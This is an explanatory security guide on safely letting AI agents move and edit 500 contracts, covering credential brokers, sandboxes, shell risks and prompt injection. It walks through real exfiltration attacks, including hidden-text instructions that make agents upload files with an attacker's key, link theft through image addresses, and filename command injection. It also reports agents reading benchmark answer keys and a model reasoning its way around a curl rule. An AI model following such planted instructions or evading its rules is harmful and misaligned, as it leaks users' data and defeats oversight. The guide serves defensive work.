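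The measure is useful for comparing settings on the same job, but it doesn't estimate the expected loss. It counts a lunch menu and a merger agreement equally, and it leaves out how likely a thief is to get the token. It also leaves out write access, even though one forged contract could do more harm than a hundred copied ones. It doesn't reflect speed either, and someone who steals the account token may copy the most valuable files in the first minute.

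It also assumes that the attacker has only the token. A tricked agent can keep asking for links, which exposes every file for which the MCP server will issue one. Box checks the user's permissions on every request, so the agent can't exceed them, but the analyst may have permission to open all 50,000 files. For server-side jobs, Box suggests a service account (an identity for software instead of a person) with access only to specific folders. If the contracts job runs this way, the agent can't obtain a link to anything outside those folders.

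### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker is a service outside the agent's reach that holds secrets for it. Some brokers add a credential to each approved request, so the agent never receives one. For the upload of a finished contract, this would work as follows:

1. An administrator stores the storage account's credential in the broker and lists the addresses and actions that it may authorise.
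2. The agent's program prepares an upload without a credential and sends it to the broker.
3. The broker identifies the agent and user, then checks the destination, the action and the folder against its rules.
4. If the request passes, the broker adds the authorisation header and sends the request to the storage service over an encrypted connection.
5. The broker returns the result, after removing any secrets from it.

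The broker has to read the request to add the header. If the program encrypts its traffic to the storage service, the program must first trust a certificate that lets the broker decrypt that traffic. AWS warns that a proxy that can decrypt traffic needs tight access controls, because it can read everything that passes through it.

Other brokers use token exchange to obtain a short-lived replacement for the long-lived credential. The transfer program proves its identity to the broker and names the task. The broker checks the request against its rules, presents its own credential to the service that issues tokens, and requests a token that permits only uploads to the deal folder for a few minutes. It gives that token directly to the transfer program, which discards it after use, while the long-lived credential stays in the broker.

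Box's MCP server gives the agent an upload token for the transfer rather than the credential behind the user's session. The weakness is that this token passes through the model. A harness could fix this by replacing the token in the tool result with a placeholder and restoring the real value when the upload runs. The harness should run the upload outside the agent's shell and restore the token only for Box's upload address. Otherwise, a planted instruction could get the agent to send the placeholder to another server and have the harness fill in the real token.

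Exchanging tokens for each file also has drawbacks. AWS can issue temporary credentials that cover a single action on a single file, but they last at least 15 minutes and each one needs a separate request to a rate-limited service. For 500 contracts, one token that covers the deal folder for the length of a small batch may be more practical. If leaked, it would expose more than a one-file link, but it never enters the model's context.

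### What the vault experiments tested

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, a broker that adds credentials to requests. On 27 September 2026, they ran code inside the product's sandbox to try to find the credential without special access. They set the expected result of each check in advance.

One experiment gave the code a connection to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The code searched its environment variables (settings that programs often use to hold secrets), 12 common locations for credential files, and places where a platform might attach secrets. It also tried to reach two cloud services that give credentials to machines. Then it sent requests to three outside "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, to test whether the vault had attached the FRED credential to those requests.

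The code found no credential. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none matched the patterns the researchers used to identify secrets. Both cloud services timed out after six seconds, and the echo services returned no authorisation header. But the request to FRED failed because the vault held the credential as a header, whereas FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration failure that leaked nothing.

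In the other experiment, code requested the current user's details from GitHub, a service that stores software code, without supplying a credential. GitHub returned an authenticated identity, which shows the vault had added a credential. Two echo services received no credential, and a request to OpenAI's service failed because it had none. Across both experiments, all 16 checks the researchers counted met their security expectations.

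The GitHub experiment is more convincing than the FRED one. The FRED request failed, so it doesn't show that the vault added the credential, and a vault that never added credentials would also have passed the leak checks. In the GitHub experiment, the vault added the credential where it should have and left it out elsewhere. This is good evidence that the basic design works, but it comes from one successful connection in a test by the product's maker.

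The tests also didn't cover several things that matter for file transfers. The successful request read a user's details but didn't upload or download a file. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, where a server sends a program to another address. Box's printed download command tells curl to follow redirects, so a company should check that its broker doesn't send a credential to the new address. The researchers also didn't test an attack on an approved destination or inspect how the vault stores its secrets.

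A broker concentrates secrets, so a single break-in can expose many of them. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which in June 2024 disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets of applications it hosted. It advised affected users to replace their secrets, though the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took all of them. A company that adopts a broker needs a quick way to replace every secret it holds.

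### What a broker cannot stop

An agent can do harm with a credential it never sees. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a contract for the agent to put the company's confidential price list in the deal folder, where the other side's lawyers can read it. If the agent follows the instruction, it asks to download the price list and upload a copy. If the rules allow it to read the analyst's files and write to the deal folder, the broker adds a valid credential to both requests, and the attacker gets the price list without stealing a token.

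Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Kenney and colleagues score each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They estimate that the vault cuts the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk from prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and the risk from a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the ordering seems right because hiding a credential doesn't reduce what it permits.

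A broker also controls only the secrets it holds. It can't protect a password that the agent finds elsewhere on the machine through the shell, and it may not detect an attacker's own credential in a request to an approved site.

Precise rules can stop some misuse. For the contracts job, the broker could allow the agent only to download the 500 listed files and add new files to the deal folder, without replacing any existing file. The agent couldn't download the price list, because it isn't among the 500. But the agent could still copy a confidential clause from one contract onto another's cover page, because both the download and the upload are part of the job.

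## Deciding whether the agent needs a shell

A credential broker can check every request to the storage service, but it doesn't control what else the agent runs on its machine. To download a contract and add a cover page, the agent needs only curl and a PDF program. A shell also lets it run every other program available to its account, and usually write new ones.

### The case for a shell

Developers like shells because one general tool replaces many special ones. Without a shell, they have to write separate tools to split a PDF, convert a Word file and compare two folders, and the agent gets stuck whenever it needs a tool that nobody wrote.

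Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured the difference on simulated office work. Most of them work at Microsoft, which sells agent products. They had Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5 act through bash (a widely used shell), a fixed set of tools, or programs that could call only those tools (close to the code mode described earlier). The benchmarks were TheAgentCompany, with 174 tasks at an imaginary software company, and APEX-Agents, with 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In each cell, the first score is for Opus-4.8 and the second for GPT-5.5.

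| How the agent acts | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools, called one at a time | 44.9%, 45.3% | 41.1%, 39.8% |
| Programs that call the fixed tools | 52.9%, 45.1% | 40.1%, 37.8% |
| Bash alone | 69.4%, 67.1% | 48.5%, 44.6% |

Bash also used 19% to 72% fewer model tokens than the fixed tools, and adding the fixed tools to bash didn't detectably improve the scores. TheAgentCompany came without fixed tools, so the researchers wrote 60, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. The gap was widest in software engineering. In corporate law, the closest match to the contracts job, every method scored about the same.

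*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also favours a general command line, based on 729 tasks on three business platforms, though its comparison with tools covers only ready-made MCP servers. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) found that an agent given the right special tools scored 13.79 points higher than one using a text-based browser, at less than half the cost. Special tools can outperform a browser and still do worse than a shell, so this finding is consistent with the other results.

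A shell therefore seems to help most when the work is varied and crosses several applications, unlike adding the same page to 500 contracts. These scores also measure only how well the agents did the work, not how safely. Mak and colleagues recommend bash only where a company can isolate the code that the agent runs.

### What a shell adds to the transfer

By default, an agent with a shell can read whatever the shell's account on the machine can read, which may include credentials that the contracts job doesn't need. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that commonly hold such credentials, including `.env` files with passwords and keys, Git passwords saved in plain text, and login files for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The agent can also run the command `env` to print any secrets stored in the shell's environment variables.

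An agent may use shell and network access in unintended ways even when nobody attacks it. While Mak and colleagues were developing their tests, some agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's marking scripts, which were in a public code repository. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers, as they were supposed to. The researchers had to block access to the repository and encrypt the files before they could trust the scores.

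### What NVIDIA's red team found

A red team attacks systems with their owner's permission to find weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of such assessments, covering agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Most of the agents worked through a chat interface. When the team managed to exploit one, it typically found the same four failures:

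- The agent had no proper access control. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- The machine could connect to any outside address.
- The agent could read secrets stored in plain text.

The team found access tokens and other credentials in Git repositories, `.env` files, shell command history, environment variables and `.netrc` files, which hold logins for programs such as curl. Some were OAuth refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens, so an attacker who steals one can have access for much longer than with a single upload token.

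Attackers often want a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets them run commands on it. One agent wrote and ran a reverse shell for the team when they claimed to be debugging. Blocking outbound connections made this kind of attack harder because the team then had to run commands through the agent, which was slower and less reliable.

Even with egress rules in place, secrets leaked through the chat. The team gave an agent ordinary-looking tasks designed to produce errors, and over several messages persuaded it that the errors were related to a secret. The agent then printed the secret in its reply. The egress rules didn't stop this because the reply travelled through a channel the agent was supposed to use. For the contracts job, the company therefore has to control who can talk to the agent as well as where its machine can connect.

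NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, so its findings can't show how common these problems are. It recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, but also Docker (a common program for running software in containers) and virtual machines. Its advice to avoid command-line tools wherever possible doesn't require an NVIDIA product.

### Why a list of permitted commands is a weak boundary

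A company that needs a shell may try to make it safe with an allowlist of commands. The harness checks each command against the list before running it. For the contracts, the list might allow curl with the storage service's address and Python for the PDF work.

The curl rule is hard to write correctly. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* calls rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile", because the same request can be written in many ways, with options before the address or with the address stored in a variable. A wildcard in Anthropic's rules matches any characters, including spaces, so a rule that allows curl, the storage service's address and then anything else would also allow a second address later in the command, and curl accepts several.

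The Python rule is worse, because it lets the agent run any program written in Python. Many less obvious commands have the same problem. NVIDIA points out that coding agents routinely need `pytest`, which runs tests, and `npm install`, which installs packages. Both can execute code supplied by an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything, which also allows the file-deletion command `devbox run rm -rf .`.

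The checker and the shell can also interpret the same text differently, so a command the checker classifies as harmless may do something else when it runs. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a more careful checker, cites a 2025 flaw in how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recognised read-only commands.

Even a better checker can't control what a program does after it starts. Anthropic says its rules against reading a file cover commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process in the sandbox however it started. A command allowlist is worth having as a second layer because it can catch simple mistakes and cover gaps in the sandbox's settings.

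### When a file name becomes a command

People outside the company may have named many of the 500 contracts, and a shell can treat part of a name as an instruction. Suppose one contract is called `Smith & Sons.pdf`, and the agent writes this command:

`add-cover Smith & Sons.pdf`

In a shell, `&` ends one command and starts another. If the agent runs `add-cover Smith & Sons.pdf`, the shell runs `add-cover` on a file called `Smith`, which doesn't exist, and then looks for a program called `Sons.pdf`. Both attempts fail and the contract gets no cover page, which is harmless. But someone could deliberately put a real command after the `&` in a filename, and the shell would run it.

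Quotation marks solve only some of these problems. If the name is `Lease $(date).pdf` and the agent puts it in double quotes, the shell still runs the `date` command and inserts the result. Quoting also doesn't help when a name starts with a hyphen, because many programs read such a name as an option. Anthropic warns that an unquoted wildcard can expand to a file name that the `find` program reads as `-delete`.

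The fix is to pass the name as data, without a shell. A developer's program can start `add-cover` directly with a list of separate arguments, such as `["add-cover", "--", "Smith & Sons.pdf"]`. In many programs, the double hyphen means that no more options follow. Saving each download under a plain name, such as `0317.pdf`, and keeping the original name in a table is safer still. A model that writes a new shell command for each file has more chances to make a quoting mistake than a developer who writes the code once.

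Paths need a similar check. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so a file called `../../payroll.pdf` can take a program that doesn't check paths outside its working folder, which is called path traversal. Checking only that the path starts with the permitted folder's path isn't enough. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in MCP's reference file server, where permission for `/work/contracts` would also have covered `/work/contracts-private`.

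A program should first find the file's real location by normalising the path and following any symbolic links (files that point to other files), then check that this location is inside the permitted folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* stresses that links must be followed before the check, because a link inside the permitted folder can point outside it. Someone could still swap the file after the check and before the program opens it, which is another reason to have the operating system enforce the limit.

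Zhang and colleagues classify path traversal and command injection as familiar software faults that an attacker can now exploit through a model's output. They could therefore be triggered by a sentence planted in a contract that leads the model to output a dangerous file name, even if every real file has an ordinary one.

### Why writing a file can amount to running code

Some files contain commands that other programs run automatically. For example, zsh, a common shell, runs the commands in the `.zshrc` file in a user's home folder whenever that user opens a new terminal window. An agent that has no shell but can write to this file could add a command to it. The command would run the next time the user opened a terminal, with the user's full permissions and outside any sandbox around the agent.

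NVIDIA's sandboxing guide lists several other files that an attacker could use this way. An attacker who edits `.curlrc`, curl's settings file, can redirect sensitive data to their own address, which is a serious risk if the agent moves files with curl. A fake copy of Python in the right folder can run in place of the real one. The agent's own settings are also dangerous because they may contain hooks (commands that the harness runs when a certain event occurs) and commands that start MCP servers.

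Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copied a project that contained a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's hook ran immediately. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the developer's answer.

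The agent should therefore save downloaded contracts in a folder where the harness never looks for settings. NVIDIA recommends blocking all writes outside the working folder, and blocking the agent from changing its own settings wherever they are stored, even with the user's approval. If the settings need changing, a person should edit them directly.

### Why removing the shell is not enough

A company might respond by removing the shell and giving the agent only narrow tools. This helps, but a tool's name and description don't limit what its software can do. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) explains that many MCP servers run on the user's machine as part of the agent's program and inherit its permissions. A server that offers one narrow tool may therefore be able to open every file the user can.

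Huang and colleagues looked for tools that an attacker could steer to files outside their proper scope. They started with 21,097 MCP servers listed in nine registries and narrowed them to open-source servers that they could install and run locally. Software and language models then searched the code for suspicious file handling, and a language model drafted a policy for each candidate tool, setting out which files it should need. The researchers planted fake credentials outside those limits and ran three tests:

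1. They called the tool with a malicious path and no sandbox, to see whether it returned the fake credentials.
2. They made an ordinary request inside a sandbox that enforced the policy, to check that the tool still worked.
3. They repeated the malicious request inside the sandbox, to check that the credentials no longer came out.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases. In 136 of them, the first test returned the exact planted text and the third didn't. For the other 14, they relied on different evidence, such as changes to files. Most of the attacks were simple, and 144 needed only a plain path.

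One of the flawed tools was `git_add` in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to files. The tool is supposed to prepare files from one project for saving, but it didn't check that the files belonged to that project. A path containing `..` could make it pick up a private key from elsewhere on the machine, and a second tool, which shows the prepared changes, could then show the key to the agent. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Requiring approval for each call might not have helped, because both calls look like routine Git work.

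The 150 cases don't show what share of MCP servers is unsafe, because the researchers tested selected candidates and counted pairs of tools and policies, not servers. They didn't measure how accurate the language model's limits were, so some cases may involve access that a tool legitimately needed. They also made the malicious calls themselves, so the study doesn't show how often an attacker could get an agent to make them. It covers only servers that run locally, while Box's server runs on Box's machines. Still, the results are strong evidence that a company can't tell what a local tool can access from its description.

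The third test also suggests sandboxing as a remedy, because the sandbox stopped the disclosure in all 150 cases while the ordinary requests still worked. AgentBound works in a similar way. Each server comes with a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, and AgentBound blocks everything else. It adds an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds and stopped most of the attacks that Bühler and colleagues tried, but it can't stop a tool from misusing access that its list permits.

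The sandbox also has to cover every tool. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox does not fully protect the system if the agent can call a helper that runs outside it. The paper describes an agent program, IronClaw, that confines the tools it runs directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server.

### Four ways to set up the job

| Setup | What the agent can run | What a tricked agent can reach | Best use |
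|---|---|---|---|
| No shell | Only the tools the company has enabled | Whatever those tools can reach | Reading, copying and moving documents |
| Single-purpose program | One fixed operation | The files and folder that the program permits | The same edit to many files |
| Disposable sandbox with a shell | Any program in the sandbox | The sandbox's contents and permitted network addresses | Edits that vary from file to file |
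| Shell on an employee's machine | Any program the employee can run | The employee's files and saved credentials | Supervised work that depends on that machine |

For the 500 contracts, the best choice is a single-purpose program, such as the cover-page tool suggested earlier, that accepts only a file number and two party names. The developer fixes the list of 500 files and the deal folder in advance, so a planted instruction can't supply a different path or web address. The program can fetch its own links, which keeps them out of the model's context window. It should still run in a sandbox, because it opens PDFs from outsiders, and a damaged or malicious one can trigger a flaw in the software that reads it.

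If the edits vary too much for a fixed program, the company should use a shell in a disposable sandbox. The employee's own machine is a poor place for this job because it holds the most material the job doesn't need, and its main safeguard is often a person who approves commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely correct, but Anthropic says people paid less attention as the number of prompts grew.

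An attacker can also target the employee directly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into running a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told Claude Code to read the machine's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. This was a single prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little reason to treat it as suspicious, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the theft.

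If the work has to happen on an employee's computer, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) can separate it from everything else there. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and gives that code access to the folder the user selects, while the user's credentials stay outside. Anthropic later moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Those servers now run like any other software the employee has installed, so a company has to choose them carefully.

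### What the sandbox should contain

Anthropic's deployment guide gives a sample configuration for a container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's kernel (the core of its operating system). A company can adapt the configuration to the contracts job.

The sandbox should contain as few of the host's folders as possible, because the agent can read everything in them. If the company uses signed URLs, the sandbox needs none, since the contracts arrive over the network and the company can install the PDF program in advance. If the company supplies the contracts in a shared folder instead, it should make that folder read-only so a mistake can't damage the source copies. It should never give the sandbox access to the control socket of the program that runs the containers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) explains that this would give the agent administrator-level control of the host, including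 every other container in the run.

The company should run the agent's commands under an ordinary account that exists only for this job, remove special system privileges, and prevent programs from gaining new ones. This gives any malicious code the agent runs less power to change the sandbox or break out of it.

The agent's file system should be read-only except for a temporary working folder. This stops an attacker from replacing programs or changing start-up files. Anthropic's sample also blocks programs in the temporary folders from running directly, although Python can still read and run a script stored there. The sample's working folder holds 500 MB in memory. The originals and finished copies together need more than 2 GB, so the company could split the job into five batches of 100 contracts.

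The company should create a new sandbox for each batch and delete it afterwards. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes collect old documents, credentials and code that an attacker could use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) adds that a sandbox shared between users can carry harmful material from one person's session into another's. The time limit should apply to every process in the sandbox. The system described in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) ends the whole session when time runs out, so that no background job keeps running.

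The sandbox should start without any secrets, including credentials that the platform adds automatically, because the agent can print whatever it finds there. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, and removes the access token that would let code in the sandbox contact Kubernetes. Signed URLs have to be in the sandbox, so it can't be completely free of secrets, but a credential broker outside it can hold every credential that lasts longer than those URLs.

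Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let malicious code escape. The contracts come from outsiders, so stronger isolation seems worthwhile. One option is gVisor, which intercepts most of a program's requests to the kernel and handles them itself. Anthropic says gVisor can make work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower, but a batch of 100 contracts probably opens too few files for this to matter. Another option is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Anthropic says one such system, Firecracker, can start in under 125 milliseconds. NVIDIA considers full virtualisation the stronger choice and says the delay is often modest compared with the time the model takes to respond.

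Strong isolation makes monitoring harder. Security teams at companies evaluating Claude Cowork found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that uses a similar sandbox should send the sandbox's logs to a separate system while it runs, because deleting the sandbox also deletes any records kept only inside it.

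## Handling instructions hidden in the files

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but the text of a contract can still influence what the agent chooses to do within those limits. Contracts include text written by the other side's lawyers, whereas a company's own database mostly contains material the company wrote. Any of those lawyers could attempt prompt injection by planting a sentence that the agent will treat as an instruction.

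### How Bob gets Alice's files

In Box's example of Alice and Bob, instructions hidden in Bob's file make Alice's agent share her confidential documents with him. The attack relies on ordinary features of shared storage. Bob adds the instructions only after sharing the file, so a scan at the time of sharing would miss them. Alice's agent finds the file while searching her account, so she never has to open or mention it. She gets the financial projection she asked for, so she has little reason to check what else the agent did.

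In tests, current models ignore most instructions planted in files, so Box slightly overstates the problem when it says that models fundamentally can't distinguish data from instructions. But models still follow some planted instructions, and an attacker can keep editing a file until one works.

Box's controls would stop the attack at different points. Administrators can already choose which tools each AI application may use, so they could let Claude write files but not share them. Alice's agent then couldn't share anything with Bob through Box, though it also couldn't share files when she wanted it to.

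Box says other controls are still in development. One would keep files labelled "Confidential" away from agents, which would protect Alice's documents but might also remove the figures she needs for her projection. Another would limit sharing to the company's own domain, which would stop Bob only if he works outside the company. Box is also exploring a confirmation step before an agent shares or deletes a file. Alice would probably notice a single unexpected request to share files with Bob, but she might miss it among a thousand routine transfer prompts.

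### Moving a file without reading it

A contract's text can't influence the model if the model never reads it. When an agent copies contracts within Box or starts a managed transfer between two services, it handles only file numbers, names and metadata, such as dates and owners. Names and metadata still carry some risk, because an outsider can write an instruction into a file name, and a folder listing puts all 500 names in the context window. A file name has much less room than a forty-page contract to make an instruction persuasive, and a company can remove the risk by having the listing tool return only file numbers.

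Signed URLs also keep file contents out of the agent's context window during the transfer. Hidden instructions become a danger afterwards, when the agent extracts text to find the parties' names while it still has a shell and a network connection. The agent might also read part of a contract by accident, for example if a PDF program prints the document's title in an error message.

Text versions don't require a shell, but they give the model the whole contract, including any text that a person looking at the page can't see.

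The choice of method therefore depends on whether the model has to read the files. If the analyst only wants copies, the agent should copy the contracts by file number without opening them. If the model has to read them, it should do so in a run with no shell, no outbound connection and no tools for sharing or changing files.

### The Claude Cowork demonstration

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes a successful attack. The test user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents, uploaded a Word file that looked like a skill, and asked Cowork to use it to analyse the folder. The Word file also contained instructions, in white type too small to see, to use curl to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's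 own file service with the attacker's access key.

Cowork's virtual machine blocked most outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to run. The agent uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account on that service, without asking the user for approval.

This attack used Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after reading a malicious guide to connecting a software tool. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, and a few demonstrations can't show how often they would succeed. But Anthropic has confirmed that this one worked.

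Ordinary documents can also carry hidden instructions, though an agent might trust a skill more than a contract because skills are meant to be followed. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an attack from October 2025 in which he asked Claude to summarise a document. Its hidden instructions made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to Rehberger's own Anthropic account. Claude's default network setting was supposed to allow only services that supply software packages, but the permitted list also included Anthropic's service. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB, enough for about 15 of the contracts. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it repeatedly until Rehberger reworked it.

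Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. On 30 October, Anthropic acknowledged that this was a mistake and that such reports were in scope. The route still worked when Cowork launched. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

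Anthropic later explained that it fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. This blocks one way to send data out, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising hidden instructions.

### An attack that steals links

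A later attack used links even more like Box's signed URLs. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for Microsoft 365, can obtain download links that work for anyone who opens them. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how a malicious skill made the agent collect links to the user's files and put them in a Teams message to the user. Copilot Cowork normally asks for approval before sending a message, but not when messaging the user. The message included images from the attacker's website, with the download links hidden in the image addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images and so sent the links to the attacker.

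The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly than the automatic setting and leaked more documents. The Teams application made the outbound connection, so the attack didn't need a shell command to send data out, and blocking egress from the agent's machine wouldn't have stopped it.

Short-lived, single-use links would have helped only if the user had opened the message late. Microsoft lets administrators block downloads from a whole site or for files with a particular label. This removes the links but also stops people from downloading, printing or syncing those files.

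### How often attacks succeed

AI developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, which report how a model performed in testing. Many of the results come from Gray Swan, an AI security company. In the table below, the Opus 4.5 result comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.7 result comes from Anthropic's account of its products. The results for the next three models come from the Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last two results come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

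| Model | Success on one attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 2.3% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not given | 94.3% within 15 |

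These results come from several tests, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 2% and 94% is large enough to make the choice of model important. The tracker is the most independent source, since Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. The worst injection result in the tracker was also for a model from NVIDIA, Gray Swan's partner on 12 new benchmarks. OpenAI measured 97.13% robustness to instructions in outside content for a newer model, so the defence failed in 2.87% of cases (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

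The results also depend on what the agent is doing and on safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, and that safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. In web-browsing tests without safeguards, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5, both with extended thinking. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's software, presumably with safeguards on. A company that runs the model in other software may not have those safeguards.

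The coding tests of Opus 4.8 and the 100-attempt test of Opus 4.7 used adaptive attackers, who change their approach after seeing how the model responds. Someone who hides an instruction in a contract usually gets no such feedback, so these tests are harder for the model than a real transfer would be. But that person can practise on the same model beforehand, since anyone can buy access to it.

A determined researcher may also find an attack that a benchmark doesn't include. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic approval mode in which no attack succeeded across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The attack set up an ordinary task in which the agent's own reasonable steps ran the attacker's code, without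 telling the model to do anything harmful.

PromptArmor's attacks succeeded five times out of five, including against Opus 4.7, even though Anthropic reports an attack success rate of about 0.1% for that model. The two results are compatible because a benchmark averages over many attacks, most of which fail, while a real attacker can choose one that works. PromptArmor claims the highest success rates against leading models from every provider for *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built around long office tasks. A low published rate is therefore a reason for a company to prefer a model, but not an estimate of the company's own risk.

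### From one attempt to 500 contracts

If *n* contracts each contain a planted instruction, and each instruction has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes that the success or failure of one instruction doesn't affect the chance that another succeeds.

| Contracts with a planted instruction | Chance of at least one success at 0.2% each | Chance of at least one success at 4.7% each |
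|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 38.2% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 91.0% |
| 500 | 63.2% | Nearly 100% |

The two rates are the single-attempt figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. The bottom row is a worst case, since it's unlikely that all 500 contracts would contain an attack. The risk depends on the number of poisoned files, not the size of the batch. Fifty poisoned contracts is more plausible, because one law firm could have drafted that many from a single template.

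The attempts may well not be independent, especially when the files share a template. If the model ignores the sentence in the first contract, it will probably ignore it in the other 49 too. The measurements for Opus 4.5 show a similar pattern. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% of the time within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some attacks seem to work fairly often and others hardly ever, so repeating them adds less than independence would predict.

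Counting successful attacks can also exaggerate how varied they are. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research suggesting that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. If the agent reads a batch of contracts in one context window, an instruction in the first can affect how it handles the rest. If the attacker has found wording that works 80% of the time, a single contract gives them an 80% chance of success.

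### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the model in its standing instructions to treat the contracts as data and ignore any commands in them. Microsoft's spotlighting technique also marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Warnings barely reduce the agent's usefulness, so it makes sense to include them.

Warnings in the prompt don't guarantee protection, though. NVIDIA found that they were the most common defence in the agents it tested and that attackers "routinely subverted" them, but it gives no counts. Its testers got past them with tricks like the false debugging claim described earlier.

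A model can also break a rule when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's system card describes a near-final version of Opus 5 that used curl to open a website despite clear instructions not to fetch web addresses that way. The model's reasoning included the rule and an argument that it didn't apply. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but this case shows that a written instruction can't replace a technical limit.

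### A second model as judge

A company can have a second model check what the first one reads or does. Anthropic's products can inspect tool results before they enter the context window, and a small, fast model is enough for this. Anthropic prefers to check then because a successful theft appears in the logs as just an authorised request.

A judge model lowers the success rate of attacks but can't reduce it to zero, because it can also be fooled. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a version of Opus 4.6 that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. A judge also tends to approve commands that look routine, and NVIDIA's testers exploited this by asking agents to install packages that contained malicious code.

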